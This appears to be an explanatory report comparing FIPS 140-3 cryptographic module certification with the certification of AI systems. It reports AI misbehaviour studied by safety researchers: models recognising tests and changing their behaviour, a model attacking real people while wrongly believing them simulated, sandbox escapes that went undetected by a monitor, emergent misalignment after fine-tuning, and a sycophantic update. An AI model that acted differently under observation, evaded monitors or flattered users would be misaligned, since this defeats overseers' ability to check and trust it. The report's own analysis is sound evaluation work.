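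Even a careful laboratory can do only so much testing, so it may underestimate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studied how scores change as models get more computing power to work on an answer, used a single scaffold and calls its results a "conservative lower bound". Underestimating how well a system summarizes contracts does little harm, but underestimating its ability to break into computer networks is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a laboratory might pass a model that criminals could later get much more out of. A standard could reduce this risk by requiring several scaffolds and a minimum amount of expert effort, and by counting the best result. That would make each test slower and more expensive, and the result would still be a lower bound.

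### Models that recognize a test

An ordinary AES program gives the same output to a laboratory as to a customer, but an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and may act differently because of them.

AISI, the British institute, described its recent findings on this on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a figure from one alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In 96% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from a single test before release, and a model that considers this possibility does not necessarily believe it or behave better because of it.

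Anthropic has tried to measure that last step. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools to examine models' internal calculations, and had a second model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The second model judged that it had done so in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

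Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. A laboratory that only searched transcripts for such mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

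Models from more than one company can recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal calculations of six models. In every model, the best detector scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found test recognition among 37 models with public weights, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. However, a detector can pick up a difference that the model never uses, so these results do not prove that all the models act on it.

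Experiments suggest that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which researchers changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test. The size and direction of such effects differ between models.

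A model that suspects a test may even behave worse, since it might conclude that harmful actions in a simulation have no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

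Good behavior deserves less weight. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, clean trials show only how it behaves in tests, and a laboratory cannot correct this by running more of them. In principles that cheema quotes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A standard could require evidence of that consistency. For now, the international network advises evaluators only to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results.

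### What a laboratory could certify today

These difficulties affect some claims about an AI system much more than others. The sorting of claims below is an inference from the CMVP and the evidence about AI tests, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Property | What a laboratory could certify | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Accounts without permission failed to copy them | Whether someone with permission might steal them |
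| Logging | The records included every action in a trial | What happens outside the logged system |
| Deployed version | The weights in use match the tested ones | How those weights behave |
| Dangerous abilities | What the model achieved under stated conditions | What more skilled users could achieve |
| Strength of safeguards | How long a stated team took to get past them | What a larger team could do |
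| Long-run goals | Nothing at present | What the model would do with more power or less supervision |

The top three rows resemble the requirements for a cryptographic module. An AI tester could try to copy the model weights from an authorized account and then from an unauthorized one, much as a CMVP tester does when entering a key. To check logging, the tester could have an AI agent carry out 100 known actions, look for 100 records, and then use an ordinary account to try to delete one. To check the version, the laboratory could compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single number, and compare it with the hash of the weights that customers are using. Customers of a hosted service never see the weights, so they would need the laboratory to make this comparison.

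NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, including technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and retaining evidence. These are broad headings, and someone would still have to turn them into assertions as narrow as the CMVP's rule about erasing keys. An AI system's boundary would also be harder to draw than a cryptographic module's, since a developer may spread the model's weights over thousands of processors and give many employees some kind of access.

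A certificate for these properties would help a buyer worried about theft or an unannounced change of model, but it would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice.

A laboratory could report a measurement of dangerous abilities or safeguards, with its uncertainty, but not a simple pass. AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards in general rather than for a single request. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. A certificate could therefore accurately state the number of experts and the hours they needed, but not that the safeguards were secure.

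The most direct way to measure a dangerous ability is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Such studies need many participants. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed using only the internet, while 15 of another 50 succeed with AI. The AI group's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points lower to 27 points higher, so the system could be useless or very dangerous. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the methodological challenges of these trials and propose solutions in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

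An average can also hide how dependable a system is. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks might always complete the same 80 out of 100, or it might fail at each task one time in five. A customer could plan around the first agent's failures but not the second's. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the reliability of AI agents.

No accepted test exists for a model's long-run goals, meaning what it would try to bring about if it were free to. A model that shares its developer's aims and a model that only finds it useful to cooperate for now could answer every question identically. They might behave differently only when they had real power or nobody was watching. A laboratory can't safely create those conditions, and it can't easily imitate them for a model that recognizes tests.

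Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers have been able to read it. This reasoning is some of the best evidence about what a model is trying to do, but it may be getting weaker. According to estimates in a report by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from an earlier limit of about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

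An AI certificate should state that nobody assessed the model's goals. The CMVP has a precedent in how it treats attacks through power consumption. Its standard covers these attacks, but the program does not yet enforce that part of the standard.

### The standards now in draft

NIST has drafted several documents on testing AI, but none sets a threshold that a system must meet. When NIST released the draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, another draft, was announced on 24 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST now uses in some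 of its work on advanced AI.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach from FIPS 140-3. It gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, because AI has so many uses that one test would not suit them all. This would help a hospital find out whether a system works on the hospital's own records. But two hospitals could design different tests, and then one would not learn much from a pass at the other. NIST is also preparing a text on AI testing for standards bodies to build on, and the 2025 outline describes an overarching framework that would fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards.

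In July 2026, NIST launched a program whose methods are closer to the CMVP's. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. As with NIST's tests of encryption algorithms, a vendor can't pass by memorizing published examples.

The international network's guide applies to more countries but leaves out much of what an AI certificate would need. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of safeguards, of AI agents or of how models tend to behave. It also excludes uplift studies and the interpretation of results.

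Independent laboratories can certify AI systems against a standard only if they can read it. The White House finalized its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it had not published the framework by 10 September. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

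The most developed ISO and IEC standards on AI cover how companies manage it. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, now has companion standards on risk management and on assessing a system's effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a 42001 certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, even according to the standard for the certification bodies. For AI agents, 42001 requires little more than that a company consider a system's "degree of autonomy" when it assesses risk.

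The European Union is the furthest along in trying to write technical standards for AI products themselves. Its AI Act sets general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has cited one of their standards in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the matching part of the law. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reported in January 2026 that no such standard was available yet. The paper describes an attempt to certify a system that recognizes emotions in faces, using a German catalogue of AI tests, but the result had no legal force under the Act.

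CEN and CENELEC plan to cover accuracy and robustness in a draft called prEN 18229-2, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds no general scientific consensus on acceptable error rates, or on how to trade one kind of error against another. The writers of FIPS 140-1 did not have to solve this problem. A system that screens for cancer makes very different mistakes from one that sorts job applications, and choosing how many to tolerate is partly a moral decision. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) adds that AI is often one component of a larger system of people and machines, so its effects depend on things outside the product. It still argues that assessors could get stable evidence from risk management combined with technical checks that others can repeat.

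### Arguing for safety instead of completing a checklist

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, which differ too much for one checklist to cover them all. The same approach could suit AI, because the developer would explain why its own system is safe, and a reviewer would look for the weakest step in that argument.

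Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the ability, citing capability tests and an uplift study, or that the model has the ability but safeguards would stop people from using it, citing the results of expert attacks on those safeguards. If the model recognized that it was being tested during the capability tests, the reviewer could ask for evidence that this did not lower its scores. A fixed checklist might record only that the developer had run the tests.

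The CMVP already requires something like a small safety case for noise sources. The vendor must explain and defend how the source produces entropy as well as supply samples, and the program accepts the lower of the two resulting entropy estimates. Reviewers of an AI safety case could follow a similar rule and accept no claim stronger than its weakest evidence supports.

Safety cases still depend on testing, however. *EvalDetectBench* describes evaluations as their main evidence across the AI industry, so an unreliable test makes the argument unreliable too. The developer who writes the case also wants to release the model. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same long document, which is less likely when they are checking whether an encrypted file still opens. A standard could reduce the disagreement by listing the claims every case must prove and the minimum evidence for each.

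A safety case could also deal with long-run goals without testing them. The developer would assume the worst about the model's goals and argue that its controls would contain the model anyway. That argument requires monitors that catch misbehavior, and AISI has tested some. In its least protected simulated sandbox, a monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer unnamed model. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. A developer could use this last result in a safety case, but only for a sandbox that has no easier way out.

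## How a certificate follows a module through changes and flaws

A laboratory's result for an AI system or an encryption module applies to the version it tested. Vendors keep changing their products after testing, so the CMVP needs rules for what happens to the certificate. NIST set out these rules in its May 2025 management manual. NIST has since archived that edition, but guidance it issued in February 2026 still relies on the manual's rule about which versions can share a certificate.

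### Which changes a certificate survives

A certificate covers only the versions it lists. A vendor that changes the code must give the module a new version number, which the module can display to its users.

According to the manual, "any user modifications invalidate a module validation". If an agency's programmer fixes a bug in a validated module, the module loses its validation, even if the fix is correct. A user may recompile the unmodified source code, but only if the module's security policy explains how.

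The rules for moving unchanged software to another computer are looser. At security level 1, a user can run a software module on a compatible operating system that the laboratory did not test, and the module keeps its validation. However, NIST and the Canadian centre make no statement that the module works correctly there or that the keys it generates are strong. An agency can therefore comply with the purchasing rule while running the module on a system where no laboratory has tested it.

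Several versions of a module can share one certificate if they match in 13 respects, including their security levels, approved services, cryptography and self-tests. For hardware, the amount of extra testing depends on how the models differ. If two devices have hard drives of different capacities, the laboratory only has to check the vendor's argument that they are equivalent and confirm that both exist. If one has a hard disk and the other a solid-state drive, the laboratory must run a complete set of regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that used to work.

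### The twelve kinds of submission

The manual lists twelve kinds of submission for new and changed modules. Every submission has to go through a laboratory, even one that only corrects the grammar of a security policy. The table groups the twelve kinds by the change involved.

| Change | Official names | Laboratory's main work | Resulting certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, with the module essentially unchanged | Vendor Update; Vendor Affirmed Operational Environment; Algorithm Update; Rebrand | Checks the documents; an Algorithm Update also needs a newly available algorithm test | Same number and expiry date, except that a rebranded module gets a new number |
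| Code or hardware changes that do not affect security | Non-Security Relevant | Confirms that security is unaffected and repeats the relevant tests | Same number and expiry date |
| New surroundings for the same module | Operational Environment Update; Port Sub Chip; Physical Enclosure | Runs full regression tests, or physical tests for a new casing | Same expiry date; a module moved to another chip gets a new number |
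| Repair of a published vulnerability | Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Tests the repair and runs a shorter set of regression tests | Same number and expiry date |
| Replacement of an outdated algorithm | Algorithm Transition | Tests the replacement and runs a shorter set of regression tests | New number, same expiry date |
| Limited security changes | Update | Tests the changes and runs full regression tests | New number and expiry date |
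| New module, or changes too large for any other category | Full Submission | Tests everything | New number and expiry date |

When a vendor claims that a change has no effect on security, the laboratory must check the claim. It goes through every assertion that applies to the module, identifies the ones the change affects, and repeats their tests. If the vendor has switched laboratories since the original validation, the new laboratory also needs the source code and the latest test report. It must confirm that the code it starts from is identical to the validated module's. Otherwise, the vendor could include an earlier change that no laboratory had examined.

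The kind of submission also determines which requirements the module must meet. After most minor changes, the module only has to meet the requirements that applied when it was first validated, but an Update or a Full Submission requires it to meet all the current ones. NIST revised its guidance on applying FIPS 140-3 four times between February and November 2026, so a vendor that improves one security function may have to bring the rest of the module up to date, which gives it a reason not to make the improvement.

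### Counting to 30%

A vendor can submit a changed module as an Update if less than 30% of its security features have changed. NIST counts these features in five categories: algorithms, keys and other sensitive values, approved services, self-tests, and security-related states, such as an error state.

Suppose a module offers ten approved services, such as encrypting a file or generating a key. A vendor that changes two of them (20%) can submit an Update, but if it changes four (40%), the laboratory must test the whole module as if it were new.

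The limit applies to each category separately. In this invented example, two vendors start with the same module:

| Category | Total | Vendor A changes | Vendor B changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0 |
| Keys and other sensitive values | 20 | 4 (20%) | 0 |
| Approved services | 10 | 2 (20%) | 4 (40%) |
| Self-tests | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0 |
| Security-related states | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0 |

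Vendor A has changed 11 features and can submit an Update, while vendor B has changed only four and needs full testing.

The percentages do not measure how important a change is. If a module has ten services, a change to the one that displays its status counts as much as a change to the one that generates every key. In a module with three services, changing any one exceeds the limit. The manual is also unclear about whether a change of exactly 30% is allowed, because the limit is "less than" 30% in one sentence, while in another no category can "exceed" 30%.

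The laboratory reviews the vendor's documents, then reports the percentage for each category and explains why it thinks the module qualifies. NIST and the Canadian centre can disagree and require a Full Submission. If the vendor wants a higher security level in any area, the module needs full testing however little has changed.

An Update saves some testing but not necessarily any waiting, because it joins the same queue as new modules.

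### Expiry and outdated algorithms

A certificate normally lasts five years, or two for the interim certificates that NIST issues to shorten the queue. It then moves from the Active list to the Historical list. An agency can keep using a Historical module if it considers where and how it uses the module and accepts the risk. A Revoked certificate is no longer valid, and nobody may cite it as evidence that a module complies with the standard.

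A vendor can start a new five-year period by submitting an Update, even for an unchanged module, as long as the module meets the current requirements. Repairing a vulnerability or replacing an outdated algorithm does not extend the certificate.

A certificate can also become Historical early if NIST stops approving one of the module's algorithms. For example, according to NIST's schedule of algorithm transitions, vendors could submit modules that encrypted with Triple-DES, an older method than AES, until 31 December 2023. FIPS 140-3 modules that encrypted with it were due to become Historical the next day, but the transition did not affect the status of modules validated under FIPS 140-2. NIST still allows modules to decrypt with Triple-DES, so agencies can read old files.

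Some transitions are milder. In February 2024, NIST stopped accepting new modules that used certain older digital signature methods, but it did not move existing modules to the Historical list for using them.

A module's certificate can also move from Active to Historical if the module contains another vendor's validated module whose certificate becomes Historical.

Vendors used to be able to respond to some transitions by changing only their documents. On 20 December 2017, according to NIST's *Archived Notices*, NIST confirmed that it would move any active certificate to the Historical list at the end of the month if it relied on certain older methods of key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. Vendors could update the security policy and the certificate without changing the module. Those whose certificates had already become Historical had until 30 June 2018 to do so.

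FIPS 140-3 makes this kind of repair much harder. A module must now indicate whether a service it performs is approved. If the vendor reclassified a service as unapproved in the documents but left the code alone, the module would still indicate that the service was approved. The vendor therefore usually has to change the code and have it tested by a laboratory.

If a vendor submits a compliant revision before the transition date, the existing certificate stays Active until the review ends, unless NIST and the Canadian centre consider the old algorithm's security problem unacceptable.

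The next large transition concerns algorithms that a powerful quantum computer could break. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST will replace them with algorithms designed to resist one. Agencies can't complete the change until validated modules include the new algorithms, and few do. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, examined 854 FIPS 140-3 validation records and found that only 23 covered either of two important new algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a version with both in April 2025, but the certificate for its cryptographic module came about 19 months later, in November 2026.

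### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

On 22 September 2021, NIST stopped accepting new modules for testing against FIPS 140-2, except for some whose vendors had already signed contracts with laboratories. It planned to keep existing certificates on the Active list for up to five more years. Ivezic (2026) reports in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that the remaining certificates moved to the Historical list on 21 September 2026.

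The modules were no less secure than the day before. NIST retired their certificates because it had replaced the standard, not because it had found new faults in the modules. Some vendors also got much less than five years from their certificates. For example, a module certified under FIPS 140-2 in September 2023 would have had only three years on the Active list.

The retirement mainly affects new purchases. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison quotes the program's instruction that agencies "should not include" Historical modules in new purchases. Allison works for CIQ, which sells Linux software and has an interest in customers upgrading, but points to a real difficulty for defense contractors. The Defense Department was due to start enforcing part of its own cybersecurity certification on 10 November, and Allison warns that a contractor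 with Historical certificates would have weaker evidence to show an auditor.

Many replacements were not ready in time. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, reported that 614 modules had full FIPS 140-3 certification. Another 285 were under review and 234 were in laboratory testing.

FedRAMP told cloud companies that they could switch to a certified FIPS 140-3 module, keep their Historical module until its replacement had a certificate, or move early to the uncertified replacement. A company that kept the old module or moved early had to record this as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP acknowledged the backlog but did not say which of these was safer, telling companies that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here".

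### When someone finds a flaw

NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists software flaws from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. NIST requires vendors to monitor the database during and after validation, and to address any flaw inside the module's boundary that affects its security. If a vendor does not, NIST and the Canadian centre can revoke the certificate.

Anyone else who believes that a validated module does not meet the standard can file a technical challenge. The laboratory that tested the module answers first, and the two governments then decide. The laboratory knows the module well but may have to admit that it missed something, so the governments' decision is an important check on its answer.

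When NIST and the Canadian centre learn of a flaw, they investigate it with the laboratory. They can revoke the certificate, add a warning to the public entry or take no action. They can also tell the laboratory's accreditor that the laboratory may not be competent enough.

The grounds for revoking a certificate include a security flaw, false information given during validation, and serious errors in the documents. A wrong version number, for example, could lead an agency to install a version that no laboratory had tested.

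Vendors and laboratories that discover a problem themselves must report it and propose a date for submitting a correction. The authorities then consider how serious the problem is, how soon the vendor can fix it, and whether the vendor came forward voluntarily. They can leave the certificate Active until the corrected module has been re-validated. This gives vendors a reason to be honest, but it also means that an agency could buy a module with an Active certificate while the authorities know it has a fault.

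### The certified version can be the vulnerable one

Suppose an agency uses version 2.0 of a validated module. On 1 March, a researcher publishes a way to steal keys from it. The vendor releases a repaired version, 2.0.1, on 5 March, and re-validation finishes on 1 June.

| Period | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Certified; flaw not public | Not yet released |
| 1–4 March | Certified; attackers know the flaw | Not yet released |
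| 5 March to 31 May | Certified; attackers know the flaw | Repaired but not certified |
| From 1 June | Normally removed from the certificate | Certified |

For almost three months, the agency can run either a certified module with a known flaw or a repaired one without a certificate. Under the purchasing rule, its data counts as unprotected plaintext if it installs the repair and as protected if it keeps version 2.0. Following the rule therefore makes the agency less secure, because attackers know how to steal the keys from version 2.0.

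The program checks repairs because a programmer working in a hurry can introduce a second flaw while fixing the first, and a vendor could use an urgent repair to bring in unrelated changes without proper testing. But the check protects an agency only if the risk of a bad repair is greater than the risk of leaving the original flaw in place. A bad repair is unlikely to be the greater risk when criminals are already using the flaw to steal keys.

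The CVE submission is meant to shorten the delay. The vendor can change only what is necessary to repair the vulnerability, and the laboratory confirms that nothing else has changed. The laboratory then tests the module against the parts of the standard that the repair affects and runs a limited set of regression tests. The vendor does not have to meet most of the requirements that NIST has added since the original validation. These submissions go into a separate queue from new modules, and NIST expects to review them faster.

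After the review, the authorities add the repaired version to the existing certificate and normally remove the vulnerable one, which effectively revokes it. An agency that waited for the certificate before installing the repair must then install it quickly, because the version it is running is no longer validated. The old version can stay on the certificate if the vendor shows that users can avoid the danger by following instructions in the security policy.

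If the vendor can fix the flaw without changing anything relevant to security under the standard, it can use the simpler Non-Security Relevant submission. If the module is still in the coordination stage of its original validation, the vendor can include the repair without starting again. The repair still has to meet the usual testing requirements.

Repairs outside the module's boundary don't need re-validation. Suppose an email program contains a validated encryption module, and a flaw in the program's image display code lets attackers take over the computer. The vendor can repair that code immediately because the certificate doesn't cover it. A vendor that draws a narrow boundary can therefore patch more of its product without re-validation, but the laboratory will have tested less of it.

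Even without an urgent flaw, vendors often finish a new version before the old one has a certificate. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reported that version 1.0.0 of its Go module had entered government review in December 2025. By February, version 1.26.0 had passed its algorithm tests. A vendor that kept replacing the version under review with its newest one might never get a certificate, but waiting means that customers receive a certificate for older code.

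An agency still has to decide what to run while a repair is being re-validated. FedRAMP's advice about the retirement of FIPS 140-2 suggests an approach, although it does not address this situation. The agency could install the repair, record the missing certificate as a risk, and close the entry when the certificate is issued. If the flaw is hard to exploit and the repair is large, the agency might reasonably keep the certified version and record the flaw instead. Either way, someone at the agency has to judge how dangerous the flaw is, which takes the kind of expertise the program was meant to spare each office from needing.

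Some agencies will not have that choice because, as Hurst points out, a manufacturer may build OpenSSL directly into its own program. Updating the agency's own copy of OpenSSL then has no effect on that program, so the agency has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new version.

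## Whether a certificate can follow an AI system that changes

A changed encryption module can keep its certificate because a laboratory can identify which requirements the change affects and retest those. Supporters and critics of AI certification disagree about whether anyone could do the same for an AI system.

Developers usually freeze an AI model's weights after training and run the same file until the next release, so a laboratory can identify the tested file by its hash. The harder problem is that a small change to the model can affect seemingly unrelated behavior, and nobody can reliably predict which.

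### Eight kinds of change

| Change | Effect on the weights | What a laboratory could compare |
|---|---|---|
| New model | New weights | Hashes of the weights |
| Further training | Many weights change, usually slightly | Hashes of the weights |
| Compression | The developer stores the weights less precisely | Hashes of the weights |
| New instructions | None | The old and new texts |
| New tools | None | Lists of tools and permissions |
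| Replaced safeguard | None, if it is a separate filter | Hashes of the filter |
| Memory that builds up in use | Usually none | Stored notes, which differ between users |
| Changed surroundings | None | Nothing inside the system |

Only the first three change the weights. A certificate that recorded only the hash of the weights would therefore stay the same after a developer gave the model an email account or removed its filter.

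Memory is harder for a certificate to cover. Some assistants save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. After a year, two customers with the same certified version may have assistants that behave differently, and no laboratory will have tested either set of notes. A few systems also keep adjusting their weights in use, so even the hash of their weights is out of date almost immediately.

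A system can also become less reliable without being changed itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one vendor's AI system estimates how risky an operation will be and another vendor's system monitors patients afterwards. The monitoring system uses the risk score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor then retrains its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. Because a given score now means something slightly different, the monitoring system may work less well.

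Customers may have different versions on the same day. As Schnurr describes, developers often send a random selection of users to an updated model and compare its results with the current model's. An AI certificate would have to state whether it covered these trial versions. If it didn't cover them, a hospital could buy a certified assistant and sometimes get answers from an uncertified version.

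### How far a small change can reach

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The retrained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none to the same questions. The researchers selected questions that brought out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

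In a second version of the training data, the user asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on that version did not show the effect. A laboratory that knew only that the developer had added 6,000 examples of code could not have told the harmless change from the harmful one. It might have repeated only the programming tests. An earlier study by Qi and colleagues, in 2023, found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

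Ordinary product updates can go wrong in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The update combined several changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem.

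An update can also raise one measure of a trait while lowering another measure of the same trait, as AISI found when it compared two Claude models' awareness of tests. A laboratory may therefore need to repeat both measurements.

The evidence on compression is more reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that models kept most of their trustworthiness when their weights were stored in four bits each, while three bits tended to reduce it substantially. But *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a compressed model can give different answers even when its score stays the same. For example, a model might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly before and after compression, but get 50 wrong that it used to get right and 50 right that it used to get wrong. If the new mistakes were all about drug doses, a hospital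 would care more about them than about the score.

These studies show that small changes can have distant effects, not that they usually do. Most updates probably leave most behavior unchanged. But a laboratory has to decide what to retest before it knows whether an update is one of the exceptions.

### Five changes in one year

In this invented example, a developer sells an AI assistant to hospitals. In January, a laboratory tests the whole system: the weights, the instructions, five tools, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The developer makes five changes later that year. The table gives the closest kind of CMVP submission for each change.

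| Month | Change | Closest CMVP submission | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Instructions tell the assistant to be warmer | Vendor Update, for paperwork | Whether a warmer assistant corrects users less often |
| April | Compressed weights, for cheaper hardware | Operational Environment Update | Which answers have changed |
| June | A sixth tool, for sending email | Update, for limited security changes | What the assistant will do with it |
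| August | A new filter, after a user gets past the old one | CVE, for repairing a flaw | Whether it lets through anything the old one blocked |
| October | Further training on medical notes | Non-Security Relevant or Full Submission | Almost any behavior |

When a cryptographic module changes, NIST requires the laboratory to identify the assertions it must test again and any it did not test the first time but should test now. Published tables make part of this work routine. For example, a table on NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* page lists assertions and their tests for each kind of part that may differ between two hardware models, such as storage devices and input/output ports.

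A laboratory can compare the February instructions with the old ones in a minute, but the comparison would not show how the new wording changes the assistant's answers. In the CMVP, correcting the grammar of a security policy is paperwork because the module never reads the policy. The assistant reads its instructions before every answer, so telling it to be warm and supportive might make it less likely to tell a nurse that a dose is wrong.

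The April change resembles moving a module to a new computer. NIST allows code changes in such a submission only if they do not affect security and the module needs them to run correctly in the new environment. It excludes even unrelated bug fixes. A laboratory can check that AES still gives the same output after the move, because any difference is an error. But a compressed model will word many answers differently, so the laboratory has to decide which differences matter.

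Adding the email tool would pass the CMVP's 30% rule if a laboratory counted tools the way it counts services, since one new tool on top of five is a 20% change. Some of the tests to repeat are obvious, such as whether the system logs every email and sends it only with permission. Other tests are less obvious but also need repeating, because the assistant can now read messages from strangers, who may hide instructions in them, and can pass on patient records that it could previously only summarize.

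The August repair fits the CMVP best. The filter is separate from the model, so the laboratory can confirm that the developer changed only the filter, repeat the attack that got past it, and rerun all the older attacks. This is close to how a CMVP laboratory confirms that a vendor has repaired a vulnerability and changed nothing else.

The October training is the clearest example of why the CMVP's categories don't work here. The developer might sincerely claim that medical notes have nothing to do with security. The assistant still offers the same number of services, though nearly all of its weights may have changed, and neither count shows whether it is now more likely to help someone make a poison.

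An AI standard with 500 assertions would not solve this problem. In an encryption module, separate pieces of code do separate jobs, so a tester can trace which functions use the code that erases keys. An AI model has no separate piece for poisons that a tester could check and find unchanged. To be safe, the tester would therefore have to treat every assertion as affected by the October training.

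### The cost of testing everything again

A laboratory could avoid the problem by repeating every test after every change. Most repeated tests of a cryptographic module give the same result unless something is broken, but an AI system's results vary by chance. The laboratory would therefore also have to decide whether a different result came from the change or from chance.

An update might double the rate at which a system gives harmful answers, from one request in 1,000 to two. A laboratory would need about 23,500 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If it checks 500 requirements at that threshold and the update has changed nothing, it can expect about 25 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more trials to detect a real change.

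The laboratory can send the same requests to both versions and examine only the answers that changed in substance. In the compression example, experts would read 100 changed answers instead of 1,000, and they would see at once if the new mistakes were about drug doses. They still could not learn anything about requests that the laboratory did not send.

### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to avoid reviewing every change to medical devices that contain AI. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can submit a change control plan when it first applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer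 does not need to apply again for each change in it.

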